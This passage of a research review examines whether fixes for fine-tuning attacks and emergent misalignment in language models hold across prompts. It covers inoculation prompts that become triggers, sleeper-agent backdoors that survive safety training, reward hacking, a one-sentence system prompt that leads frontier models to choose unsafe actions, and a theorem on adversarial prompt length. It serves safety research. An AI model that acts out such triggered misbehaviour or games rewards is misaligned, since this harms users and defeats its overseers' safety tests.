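Wang and colleagues traced much of the effect to a pattern in the model's hidden states that is also active when it processes quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding this pattern to the original GPT-4o made it misbehave, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misbehaviour.

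### How misalignment rates differ from ASR

Attack success rate (ASR) measures how often a model gives harmful answers to harmful requests. Tests for emergent misalignment mostly use harmless, open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and measure how often the answers are malicious or unethical. The original model usually scores close to zero on these tests, so there is less baseline to subtract than with ASR.

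A model can have a high ASR and still do fairly well on tests of emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request, which would presumably have a very high ASR. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, all in a few narrow areas, and showed no general malice. Evidence about emergent misalignment therefore doesn't directly show how often a repaired model will answer harmful requests, though it can show whether training leaves behind behaviour that standard tests miss.

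Misalignment rates from different papers aren't directly comparable, because the standards for judging answers differ. Wang and colleagues used a stricter standard for calling an answer misaligned than Betley and colleagues did, and didn't count an answer as misaligned merely for expressing a desire for power.

### Apparent cures

Emergent misalignment seemed easy to reverse at first. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model on secure code after training on insecure code had made it misaligned. After about 120 examples, its misalignment rate was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving a rate of 0.5%, even though the advice had nothing to do with code.

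The repair was less complete on other measures. On a broader set of questions, every kind of misbehaviour became less common, but some were still above their original rates after 180 training steps. The model repaired with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good data from the original domain reverses the bad training, while good data from another domain mainly stops the misbehaviour from spreading. They add that their results don't show that light fine-tuning can fix every kind of misaligned behaviour.

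In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tried a similar repair on three sizes of GPT-4.1. They trained each model on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and then on correct answers to the same questions. They measured harmfulness with 320 prompts designed to provoke abuse, stereotypes or dangerous advice, taking ten answers to each and scoring only the worst from 0 to 1.

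The full-size model's harmfulness score fell from 0.80 to 0.18 after the repair. The original models averaged 0.07, so the repair removed roughly 85% of the added harmfulness. The average for the two smaller models, mini and nano, calculated from the published scores, fell only from about 0.67 to 0.56. In a parallel experiment that used insecure code and then secure code for training, nano's score rose slightly after the repair, from 0.21 to 0.23.

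Vaugrante and colleagues suggest that larger models may be easier to repair. But they trained the nano model with a learning-rate setting 20 times lower than the others', which could explain why it changed so little. The mini model had the same setting as the full model and still didn't fully recover, so size may well matter.

The results also depended on the test. After the trivia repair, the three models' average harmfulness was still 0.43, but they scored only 0.09 when choosing between stated intentions and 0.14 when rating their own character. An acceptance test that relied on a model's description of itself would have made the repair look much better than it was.

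### Ten thousand good examples and a coding prompt

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) changed the system prompt after the repair. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. They tested each model on eight of Betley and colleagues' questions, with 100 answers per question and three training runs. Another model discarded incoherent answers and scored the rest from 0 to 100 on how well they matched human values. Answers scoring below 30 counted as misaligned.

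They asked the questions once without a system prompt and once with one that told the model to fill in a template and return its answer as Python text. This prompt contains no instruction to behave badly, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under it. Any misalignment that appears with the coding prompt must therefore come from the training, unlike most of the rebound after the best refusal repairs.

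After 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers without the system prompt. With the coding prompt, the rate was 0.41%.

This residue is very small. Each condition had at most 2,400 answers, so 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues describe the rate without the prompt as ten times lower, which would be about one answer. If the prompt made no difference, a split of at least ten to one in this direction would occur only about 0.6% of the time. That calculation assumes the answers are independent, but the misaligned ones were concentrated in two of the eight questions.

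The repair also removed most of the misbehaviour under the coding prompt. We can estimate how bad the unrepaired model was from another GPT-4o model, trained on 90% insecure code and 10% good data, which gave misaligned answers 25% of the time with this prompt. If the unrepaired model was about as bad, the good examples removed roughly 98% of the misbehaviour, far more than the 44% that ROPD achieved on Llama 2 with mismatched templates.

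Some misbehaviour also remained in GPT-4.1 and in DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek-V3.1 still showed it after training on about 43,000 good examples. It also appeared with a second set of good data, and under other cues such as a note that the user was a professional programmer. So the effect seems real and fairly general.

All of these repairs used ordinary conversation, so the models saw few if any examples of good behaviour in a coding context. Training on secure code might work better, because it would directly contradict the bad examples. Wang and colleagues' results give this some support, since secure code reduced insecure code more than health advice did. To find out, researchers could repair a model with secure code and then test it under the coding prompt.

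### Mixing good and bad data

The results were much worse when Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and the same kind of good conversation together. With 20% insecure code, the misalignment rate with the coding prompt was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. At 90%, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. Without the prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture up to 90%, so a GPT-4o model trained almost entirely on insecure code could pass the standard test.

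The order of the good and bad examples seems to matter a great deal. In the repair experiment, GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 bad examples and then 10,000 good ones, and its misbehaviour rate under the coding prompt was 0.41%. If the same examples had been mixed together, 37.5% of them bad, the rate would probably have been 22% to 25%, over 50 times higher, judging by GPT-4o's results with 20% and 90% bad examples. This is probably because a model trained on a mixture has to keep fitting the bad examples until the end, and can do so by misbehaving only in coding contexts, whereas repair training no longer rewards misbehaviour. The comparison is encouraging for repair, but it is rough because the amounts of training may have differed.

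The cue can also be in the user's message. In another experiment, the training data mixed ordinary recipes with fish recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient. A GPT-4o model trained on 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The judge excluded recipes from this count, so the misbehaviour had spread beyond food.

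Wang and colleagues had also trained GPT-4o on mixtures, and saw only mild misalignment even with 75% insecure code. But at 5% insecure code, the internal pattern linked to dubious characters was already more active, although the standard test showed no misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues likewise found misalignment at 5% when they used the coding prompt. Both results suggest that the standard test missed a change that had already happened inside the model.

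### Inoculation prompts can become triggers

Inoculation prompts are meant to prevent the problem during training, so that no repair is needed. *Inoculation Prompting* illustrates the idea with training responses that are all in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompt includes an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learns to write in capitals but still answers in English without that instruction.

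*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment on standard tests from about 7% to between 0.2% and 0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion weights.

The model may learn to misbehave whenever it sees something like the training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 by training it on insecure code with a system prompt that described the assistant as malicious. They then tested it under system prompts with harmless instructions to be honest or to seek the truth. The inoculated models gave a substantial share of misaligned answers, while the original model and models trained on secure code did not. The inoculated models also misbehaved at a high rate under the inoculation prompt itself, but this is weaker evidence because there they were openly told to be malicious.

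A second experiment trained models on 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's biography, among 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers when asked their name in a particular format. Inoculation with a prompt that told the model to play an unexpected character almost eliminated this in most of the ten training runs when the models were tested without a system prompt. When the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, the rate was nearly 100%, higher than without inoculation. Prompts with the opposite meaning also brought the behaviour back, as did some that shared only a few words with the original.

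These results varied widely. Under one loosely related prompt, some training runs never produced the persona and others produced it 90% of the time. The researchers excluded one run in which inoculation failed even without a system prompt. With a different inoculation prompt, only close paraphrases brought the persona back. Developers who use inoculation therefore can't easily predict which prompts will become triggers.

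An excuse in the user's message can have a similar effect. In one dataset, users asked for insecure code and explained that they needed it for teaching. GPT-4.1 models trained on this dataset behaved well on standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question came with a similar classroom explanation. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%.

Two later papers found the same weakness in other settings. In one, *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) report that prompts which negate the inoculation prompt, copy its structure or share its keywords can bring the misbehaviour back. They replaced the inoculation prompt with a small adapter trained to misbehave, which they attached during the main training and then removed. This left fewer and weaker triggers. But the versions that best preserved the useful skill left more triggers, and the overall comparison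 with other methods was highly uncertain.

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) used the inoculation prompt on all the training data except a small set of clean examples, 5% of the total. They showed the model these examples repeatedly, under varied prompts that didn't ask for the bad behaviour. In all six set-ups, this reduced bad behaviour under prompts that didn't request it. This fits the earlier account of spurious correlations, because the clean examples separate the useful skill from the bad behaviour. Accidentally including bad examples in the clean set substantially increased the unrequested bad behaviour.

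Some evidence also suggests that inoculation does more than hide the behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that part of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present during the test. If the model had only learned to misbehave whenever it saw that prompt, we would expect no protection in that test.

### Training on the model's own answers

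The strength of these triggers depends partly on whether a model is trained on its own answers (*on-policy*) or on answers from another source (*off-policy*). Dubiński and colleagues had models give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then fine-tuned each model on its own answers or on another model's. They ran similar tests with insecure code and bad security advice that users had requested for teaching. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers when the test used the training prompt or, for the teaching data, an imitation of it.

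| Model and training data | Another model's answers | Its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, false trivia | 21.6 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, false trivia | 18.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, false trivia | 16.1 | 15.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, false trivia, stricter filter | 11.5 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice for teaching | 11.6 | 0.0 |

On-policy training, which uses the model's own answers, usually reduced misalignment, sometimes completely, but made almost no difference to Qwen3-32B in one of the versions shown. The results may depend partly on how much the model's own answers differed from GPT-4.1's. The stricter filter left GPT-4.1 answers that were less typical of Qwen, and the gap between the two sets then became large. In a further test with five levels, misalignment generally increased as the answers became less probable under the model's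 original weights.

A plausible reason is that training a model on its own answers changes its weights little, because it already gives false answers under the prompt. Another model's answers also differ in style and content, so the prompt no longer accounts for everything the model has to learn. This is a reason to include in repair the on-policy step that ROPD's published algorithm lacks, although these experiments tested inoculation rather than repair.

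Reasoning in the training data also seemed to help DeepSeek-V3.1. The model gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time when its training answers included another model's written reasoning, and 6.3% when it was trained on the same answers without the reasoning. Its rate in the earlier off-policy experiment was 18.4%, so most of the drop to 3.1% came from something other than reasoning. That may have been length, since the earlier answers had at most eight words and the new ones at least 20. Reasoning didn't help Qwen3-32B, which gave misaligned answers 17.0% of the time with it and about 15% to 16% in the earlier experiment.

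### Conditional and unconditional misalignment

Dubiński and colleagues explain their results by dividing misalignment into a conditional part, which appears only with a cue from the training data, and an unconditional part, which appears without one. Fine-tuning can reduce its loss by changing the model's general behaviour, tying new behaviour to a context, or both. GPT-4o showed both parts after training on insecure code alone, giving misaligned answers 20% of the time on ordinary prompts and 65% of the time on prompts that resembled coding tasks. Good data and inoculation prompts remove most of the unconditional part but leave some of the conditional part.

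The misbehaviour depends on the cue but extends beyond the original bad task. When the cue is present, the model gives harmful advice and expresses extreme views on unrelated subjects, as it would with ordinary emergent misalignment.

The division is useful, but it describes the results more than it explains them. The size of each part depends on which prompts the researchers try. Even a test without a system prompt has a format, which may resemble the training data. Zero unconditional misalignment can only mean that none appeared under the ordinary prompts in the test. The earlier finding that similar internal states predict when a behaviour returns suggests that prompts with and without a cue differ only in degree.

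### Safety training on chat and misbehaviour on other tasks

The largest reported amount of misalignment remaining after further training was in models trained through a realistic process. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied models that had learned *reward hacking*, which means getting high scores in training by cheating, and had become more broadly misaligned as a result. According to Dubiński and colleagues' account of the paper, safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of *agentic* tasks, in which a model carries out several steps instead of just answering a question.

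The 70% is a share of the original effect, so a misalignment rate of 10% would have fallen only to 7%. The comparable share for GPT-4o under the coding prompt was about 2%, by the rough estimate above. However, the 70% is the worst result among several tests, and agentic tests change much more than the prompt, because the model faces a different kind of task and has more ways to cause harm. The result is strong evidence that safety training on chat may not carry over to other kinds of work, but weaker evidence about the effect of changing a system prompt.

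MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and reported that Anthropic had started using it to train its Claude models. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that it worked better in that study than in their own experiments because the training was probably on-policy and included reasoning, and because cheating on a task may be less closely associated with malice than insecure code or a Nazi persona is. When MacDiarmid and colleagues tried an off-policy version, rewriting the prompts of finished attempts and then fine-tuning on them, misalignment still appeared, especially on agentic tests. This supports the idea that the source of the answers matters.

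### Planted and accidental triggers

Behaviour tied to a trigger can survive safety training. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to behave maliciously when a trigger was present. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this behaviour persisted in some conditions through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour.

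Someone who plants a trigger knows what it is and can make it very specific. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tied bad behaviour to a password and included training examples that paired wrong passwords with good answers, so the model learned to distinguish the right password from similar ones. Even the most effective wrong password produced far less bad behaviour than the correct one.

Accidental triggers are usually less precise, because the data rarely contain such near misses. A model trained on insecure code may misbehave when a prompt contains a Python template, a web application or a mention of programming. A tester can more easily find the behaviour with approximate cues, but ordinary users are also more likely to set it off. The tester still needs some idea of what the bad data looked like. In Guo and colleagues' supply-chain attack, the firm could sensibly start with prompts related to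 SQL.

The two cases also differ in how strong the behaviour is. A planted trigger works well because someone has trained the model until it does, but the accidental coding trigger worked in 0.41% of answers after 10,000 good examples. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore good evidence that triggered behaviour can survive repair, but not that an accidental trigger will survive at full strength.

### Smaller replications

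Several researchers have posted follow-up experiments on an online forum. In the best controlled one, the author fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice, using different system prompts during training, and evaluated about 200,000 answers. The author planned part of the analysis in advance and also ran the model without fine-tuning under the same prompts, which turned out to be essential. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers on eight questions.

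| Prompt used in training | Trained model, no system prompt | Trained model, training prompt restored | Untrained model, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the assistant as malicious | 0.0 | 36.8 | 39.7 |
| States a neutral fact | 0.4 | 22.6 | 0.2 |

The untrained model was just as bad under the prompt in the first row, so that row is not evidence of hidden misalignment. In the second row, nearly all of the misbehaviour came from training. Neutral facts that the model had never seen as prompts triggered misaligned answers about as often, at rates of 17% to 25%, while the untrained model gave none under any of them. Many real system prompts contain facts, such as the date or a description of a product, so an irrelevant training prompt may leave a more dangerous trigger than one that openly asks for bad behaviour.

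Kwon and colleagues' inoculation prompt also described the assistant as malicious, so the prompt, rather than the training, may have caused much of the misalignment they measured under it. In the forum experiment, the model trained with the malicious prompt gave no misaligned answers under a prompt with the opposite meaning. This result differs from that of the Hitler experiment on GPT-4.1, but it covers only one base model and one dataset.

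Another forum experiment found that training with a meaningless system prompt suppressed broad misalignment until the prompt was used again. This is weak evidence on its own because the experiment used only one training run for each prompt. The models still gave bad medical advice with or without the training prompt, which suggests that the subject of a question, like the system prompt, can act as a cue.

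In one case, the good training data itself seemed to cause the problem. A researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B as a safe control, using the same 10,000 good conversations that Dubiński and colleagues had used for repair. Qwen's chat template automatically added its default system prompt to every example. The trained model gave misaligned answers 5.0% of the time under that prompt and 2.1% when the sentence identifying the model as Qwen was removed from it. The original model gave none in 650 answers under either prompt.

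The gap appeared in all three training runs, at 2.9, 4.2 and 3.7 points, so it probably isn't a chance result from one run. But the default prompt also made more answers incoherent, and the test discards those. Counting them reduces the gap in the first run from 2.9 points to 1.7. Nearly all of the gap came from 18 questions that the researcher had written, mostly about practical decisions, and there was almost no gap on the eight standard questions.

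The cause is uncertain. The conversations may not have been entirely good, because only their final answers were new. The earlier turns came from an older collection, and an audit of that collection found that about 6% of the preferred answers were not harmless. The training may also have weakened Qwen's original safety training, mainly in the format that it used. Either way, a repair can add a small amount of prompt-dependent misbehaviour. When the remaining misbehaviour is as low as 0.41%, researchers should also compare the repaired model with one trained only on the good data.

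## Whether a repair is in the weights

A repair may still be durably in the weights when harm returns under a new prompt, although Guo and colleagues conclude from the rebound that it was not.

That conclusion follows only if safety stored in the weights would appear under every prompt, but a model can refuse under one prompt and comply under another with the same weights. The repair changed only the weights, so the large drop in ASR under SELF must come from that change.

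If a firm added a safety prompt to the attacked model without changing its weights, deleting the prompt would bring back all the damage. ROPD's repair used only SELF but probably made the model safer under RAW too, since the repaired model's ASR under RAW was well below both earlier estimates for the attacked model.

The useful question is what the repaired weights do under each prompt. "In the weights" could then mean any of three things, each of which needs its own test:

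| Meaning | Evidence against it | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is safe under every prompt | One prompt under which harmful answers are common | Tests can't establish it, because they cover only the prompts tried |
| The model behaves like the original under every prompt | A template where the excess ASR is clearly above an agreed margin | An excess within the margin under many templates, including some that the defender didn't choose |
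| The mechanism behind the harm is gone | Harm that returns more easily than in a similar model that nobody attacked | No such difference in several kinds of test |

A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. A model that refuses everything is safe under every prompt but behaves nothing like the original. A perfect copy of the original Gemma 2 would still answer half of the harmful requests under ATTACK. A model could also match the original's ASR in every test we run and still carry effects of the attack that those tests don't trigger.

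### Safe under every prompt

Under RAW, both ROPD's model and the original Llama 2 fail this standard, so a repair that only restores the original's behaviour can't meet it.

Much newer models can also turn harmful when the system prompt changes. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models 100 invented scenarios from fields such as healthcare and finance. Each scenario listed three harmful actions already taken and asked the model to choose the next action from two safe and two unsafe options. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe action. When the system prompt included one additional sentence, they chose unsafe actions in 91% to 98% of scenarios.

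The sentence had this effect only when the earlier actions were harmful. When they were all safe, no model chose an unsafe action more than 8% of the time. Rodríguez Salgado suggests that safety training mostly teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and that models treat a record of past actions as a demonstration of how to behave. Most smaller models from the same companies were less affected, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 14% and GPT-5.4 nano at 7%.

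The exact rates are uncertain. In a second experiment that also combined the sentence with three harmful actions, Opus 4.7 chose unsafe actions about 70% of the time, compared with 91% in the first experiment, and GPT-5.4 mini did so 5% of the time, compared with 22%. Each model answered each scenario once, with its reasoning switched off where possible, and named an action but didn't carry it out. The paper is from May 2026, so it doesn't cover later models. Still, a rise from zero to 70% is far too large to be noise.

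Nobody had attacked or repaired these models. If safety is in the weights only when it holds under every prompt, then these models' safety isn't in the weights either. That standard may be a sensible long-term goal, but it is no use for telling a good repair from a bad one.

#### A theorem about worst-case prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that no model of a certain kind is safe under every prompt. They treat the model's output as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

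$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

$\alpha$ is the weight of the bad source before any prompt. Every sentence has a score from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good behaviour. The theorem assumes that $\alpha$ is above zero and that the bad source's average score is at most some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the prompt. It also assumes that the sources remain distinguishable, meaning that in text drawn from the bad source, the log-probability of each further sentence is on average more than $\beta$ higher under the bad source than under the good one.

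A prompt $s$ shifts the balance between the sources. Their relative weight becomes

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

If the prompt consists of $n$ sentences typical of the bad source, the second factor is roughly $e^{\beta n}$ or more, and this growth eventually overcomes any small $\alpha$. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt of length

$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

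brings the model's average score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$, for any positive $\varepsilon$. Suppose $\alpha$ is one in a million, $\beta$ is 5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. Then $n = (13.8 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5 = 3.5$, so about four sentences are enough. A repair that made the bad source a thousand times rarer would add only 1.4 sentences.

A safety prompt at the start gives limited protection. Under further assumptions, the length of prompt needed to guarantee misbehaviour grows in proportion to the length of the safety prompt. In an experiment on Llama-2-13B-Chat, the default safety prompt delayed the loss of good behaviour by about one sentence. The researchers had to substitute a model fine-tuned to behave badly for the bad source, because there is no known way to extract the real one.

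According to the paper's abstract, the result covers any behaviour that a model shows with nonzero probability, "within the limits of this framework". Those limits exclude some behaviours of this kind. Suppose a model writes a harmful sentence 1% of the time, regardless of what came before, so no prompt can raise that rate. The chance of $n$ harmful sentences in a row is $0.01^n$, which eventually falls below any fixed $\alpha$. The model therefore contains no source that keeps behaving badly, and the theorem doesn't apply.

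This example is unrealistic because real models respond to context, but it shows how much depends on the assumption that bad behaviour persists once it has started. Training a model to return to refusing after a harmful opening, as in the deeper alignment described earlier, might make that assumption less accurate.

The theorem also doesn't show whether an attacker could find such a prompt or would have room to enter it, and it doesn't cover filters outside the model. It doesn't predict the rebound from SELF to RAW either, because it concerns prompts chosen to bring out the bad source, and RAW is a fixed format. It would apply to the original model as much as to a repaired one.

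### Like the original under every prompt

This is a fairer standard for a repair, and excess ASR measures it directly. When the attack and the ROPD repair both used SELF, the repaired Llama 2's excess ASR was at most 1.1 points under each of the three templates.

To show that two models are equivalent, the plausible range for the difference between them has to lie within a margin set in advance. Finding no significant difference is not enough. The usual test uses a 90% interval, which for ROPD under RAW runs from about −2.4 to 4.6 points, so ROPD would pass with a margin of five points but fail with a margin of four.

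On Llama 2, ROPD nearly restored the original model's behaviour when the repair covered the attack template, including when the repair and the attack both used RAW. In the only mismatched case tested under the attack template, it left an excess of 33.9 points.

In the more realistic mismatch, the attack uses the ATTACK template and the repair uses SELF, because a defender can't use a template that only the attacker knows. Guo and colleagues write that the true attack success rate is the one measured under the attack template, but in their main results they again report only the rate under SELF.

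Equal rates of harmful answers also don't prove that two models behave alike. Under RAW, the original Llama 2 answered about 130 of the 700 requests harmfully, and ROPD's model about 138. If their failures were unrelated, both models would answer only about 26 of the same requests harmfully, and they would differ on more than 200. Comparing the answers request by request would show whether the models fail on the same ones.

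Another option is to compute the KL divergence between the two models' output probabilities on harmful requests under each template. ROPD already minimises an approximation of this divergence under the repair template, so measuring it under the others would take little compute and wouldn't need a judge model.

### The mechanism behind the harm is gone

"The mechanism" could mean the ability to write harmful answers or the changes that the attack made to the weights. The original model already had the ability, as its ASR under RAW shows, so a repair that aims to restore the original would leave that ability in place. We can reasonably ask only whether the repair removed the attack's changes.

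The earlier single-layer sketch shows how a repair could hide those changes instead. Suppose a request has the hidden state $(1, 2, 0)$ under SELF and $(1, 0, 2)$ under RAW, and an attack under SELF adds $(1, 2, 0)$ to the weights that make a harmful answer more likely. The attack's push towards harm is the dot product of the hidden state and this added vector, which is 5 under SELF and 1 under RAW.

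A repair under SELF can subtract $(1, 2, 0)$, which removes the harmful change completely. A repair under RAW only has to cancel a push of 1, which it can do by subtracting $0.2 \times (1, 0, 2)$. This reduces the push under RAW to zero but leaves a push of 4.8 under SELF, 96% of its original size. If the states are more alike, $(2, 1, 0)$ and $(2, 0, 1)$, the same calculation leaves 36% of the push under SELF. ROPD's mismatched repair left about 56% of the added harm under SELF, which is between these two cases.

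Guo and colleagues don't report testing the repaired models' internal states or how quickly the models relearn harmful behaviour, so we don't know whether ROPD removed the attack's changes. The indirect evidence is mixed. The RAW repair of a RAW attack also worked under SELF, as we would expect if it had reversed the attack. But ROPD's gentle edits could leave much of an attack in place.

#### Abilities that survive fine-tuning

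Researchers suspect that fine-tuning tends to hide abilities instead of deleting them, partly because of older experiments. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small models on tasks such as counting a particular letter, then fine-tuned them to count a different one. In some cases the models appeared to lose the first ability, but deleting just 5 to 15 neurons brought it back. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had added a thin "wrapper" over an ability that was still there.

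An attack is also fine-tuning, so it too may be a wrapper over refusals that are still largely intact. That would fit the earlier finding that attacked models can still detect harmful requests internally. A repair might then remove the attacker's wrapper or add a second one, and the model could behave the same way under the repair template in either case.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They lowered its toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two possible continuations. The training barely changed the weights that promote toxic words, but it made them less active. When the researchers made seven of these weight vectors easier to activate, the score rose to 0.458.

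A later paper co-authored by Lee, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), found this explanation incomplete. The researchers took four models from before DPO, including Llama-3.1-8B, and set only the most toxic neurons in each to their activity levels after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the drop in toxicity. Most of the rest came from small shifts across very many neurons.

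The toxic weights survive training, as Lee and colleagues found, but their reduced activity explains only a small part of the improvement. Someone who inspected only a few suspicious neurons in a repaired model could therefore miss most of what the repair changed. Both DPO studies concern toxicity that models learned in pretraining, so they are only background on whether a repair reverses a later attack.

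#### Blocking a behaviour and removing it later

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, July 2026) gives more direct evidence about behaviour that fine-tuning has added. Nadaf looked for the internal source of emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf ran the same responses through the model twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. The differences between the model's hidden states in the two runs gave a small set of directions, called a *persona subspace*.

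Fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7% of the model's answers to broader questions misaligned. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from the hidden states throughout training, the rate was 0.0%. Removing random directions instead left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned while the text remained coherent.

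Removing the directions after training, while the model generated its answers, reduced misalignment by only 36% (95% interval 17% to 52%). The directions therefore seem necessary for the misalignment to form but account for only about a third of it afterwards. The model may learn other ways to produce the same behaviour during training, or the later intervention may be weaker. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

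Blocking comes too late for a firm that has already merged a harmful adapter. A firm that trains on a suspicious dataset itself could try it, but might lose much of what it wants the model to learn. In this experiment, blocking also removed the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. That behaviour was itself bad advice, so the result doesn't show that blocking would also remove a harmless skill such as SQL.

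Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the weights after training, and none removed the misalignment. Nadaf tested one of these edits by pushing the edited model's hidden states along the persona directions with increasing strength. The misalignment returned at the same push strength as without the edit. If the edit had removed the underlying structure, it should have taken a stronger push to bring the misalignment back.

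This test could be useful for repaired models, but they need to be compared with the original model, because a strong enough push misaligns that model too. A repaired model that becomes misaligned at the same strength as the original may have lost everything the attack added, while one that becomes misaligned at a lower strength probably retains some of it. The results come from a single model and concern emergent misalignment, so refusals could behave differently.

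#### How quickly the harm comes back

Another way to look for traces of the attack is to measure how quickly the model relearns the harmful behavior. A model with a hidden ability should need less training to show it again, just as people often relearn a forgotten language faster than they learned it the first time.

Jain and colleagues tested this with small models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The control was a model that had never seen twists in its first training. Some of the fine-tuned models still wrote many twists at the start, so the fairest comparison is with the two that began at the control's level of 12%:

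| Model | Start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to avoid twists, first version | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned to avoid twists, second version | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The models that had once written twists relearned them faster than the control learned them, although the control eventually caught up. Nearly all the percentages in the full results are close to multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each may be based on only 16 stories. The gap at 30 steps is therefore weak evidence by itself. But the fine-tuned models' training loss also fell much faster than the control's, which is further evidence that they relearned twists faster.

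To apply this test to ROPD, researchers could fine-tune the repaired model on a small set of harmful examples and count the updates needed to reach a chosen ASR. The best control would be the original model after training on clean SQL data, because it would have the same skill without ever having been attacked. Let $N$ be the number of updates that each model needs:

$$\text{relearning ratio} = \frac{N_{\text{repaired}}}{N_{\text{control}}}$$

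A ratio well below 1 would suggest that part of the attack remains. The researchers should measure the ratio under both RAW and SELF, since traces of the attack might be easier to reactivate in the attacker's format.

The training would have to be slow enough to show a difference in speed. The earlier fine-tuning attack on the original Llama-2-7B-Chat took only six updates, so a repaired model could be faster by only a few updates. A lower learning rate or fewer harmful examples would spread the change over more updates.

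The closest existing evidence comes from the three rounds of attack and SSRD repair described earlier, in which the attacks gradually became less effective. This is mildly encouraging, because leftover damage should have made each new attack easier. But those tests measured the attack success rate at the end of each attack, not how quickly it rose. Even slow relearning wouldn't prove that the damage had been removed, because a repair could make harmful training less effective while leaving the first attack's changes in place.

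## Training a repair to hold across prompts

Every repair in the ROPD experiments used a single template, and Guo and colleagues leave it to future work to develop a repair that holds when the prompt changes. Research on emergent misalignment suggests two methods that might help. A developer can add examples of safe behaviour in the contexts where the model misbehaved, or penalise the model for acting differently when only the context changes. Both methods train the model directly in contexts where a single-template repair relies on generalisation.

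### Consistency training

Penalising differences between contexts is known as *consistency training*. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, give its general loss as

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\Big[d\big(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),\, f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is a request, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two contexts for it, $f_\theta$ is whatever the developer compares, such as the model's answer or its hidden states, and $d$ measures the difference. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over requests and pairs of contexts.

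A model that complies with every harmful request in every context has a loss of zero, so the formula rewards agreement and not safety. In practice, the developer chooses one context where the model behaves well and trains the other to match it. The simplest version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), does this with ordinary fine-tuning:

$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid \tilde{x}_i)$$

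Here $y_i$ is the model's own answer to a prompt without the trigger, and $\tilde{x}_i$ is the same prompt with the trigger added.

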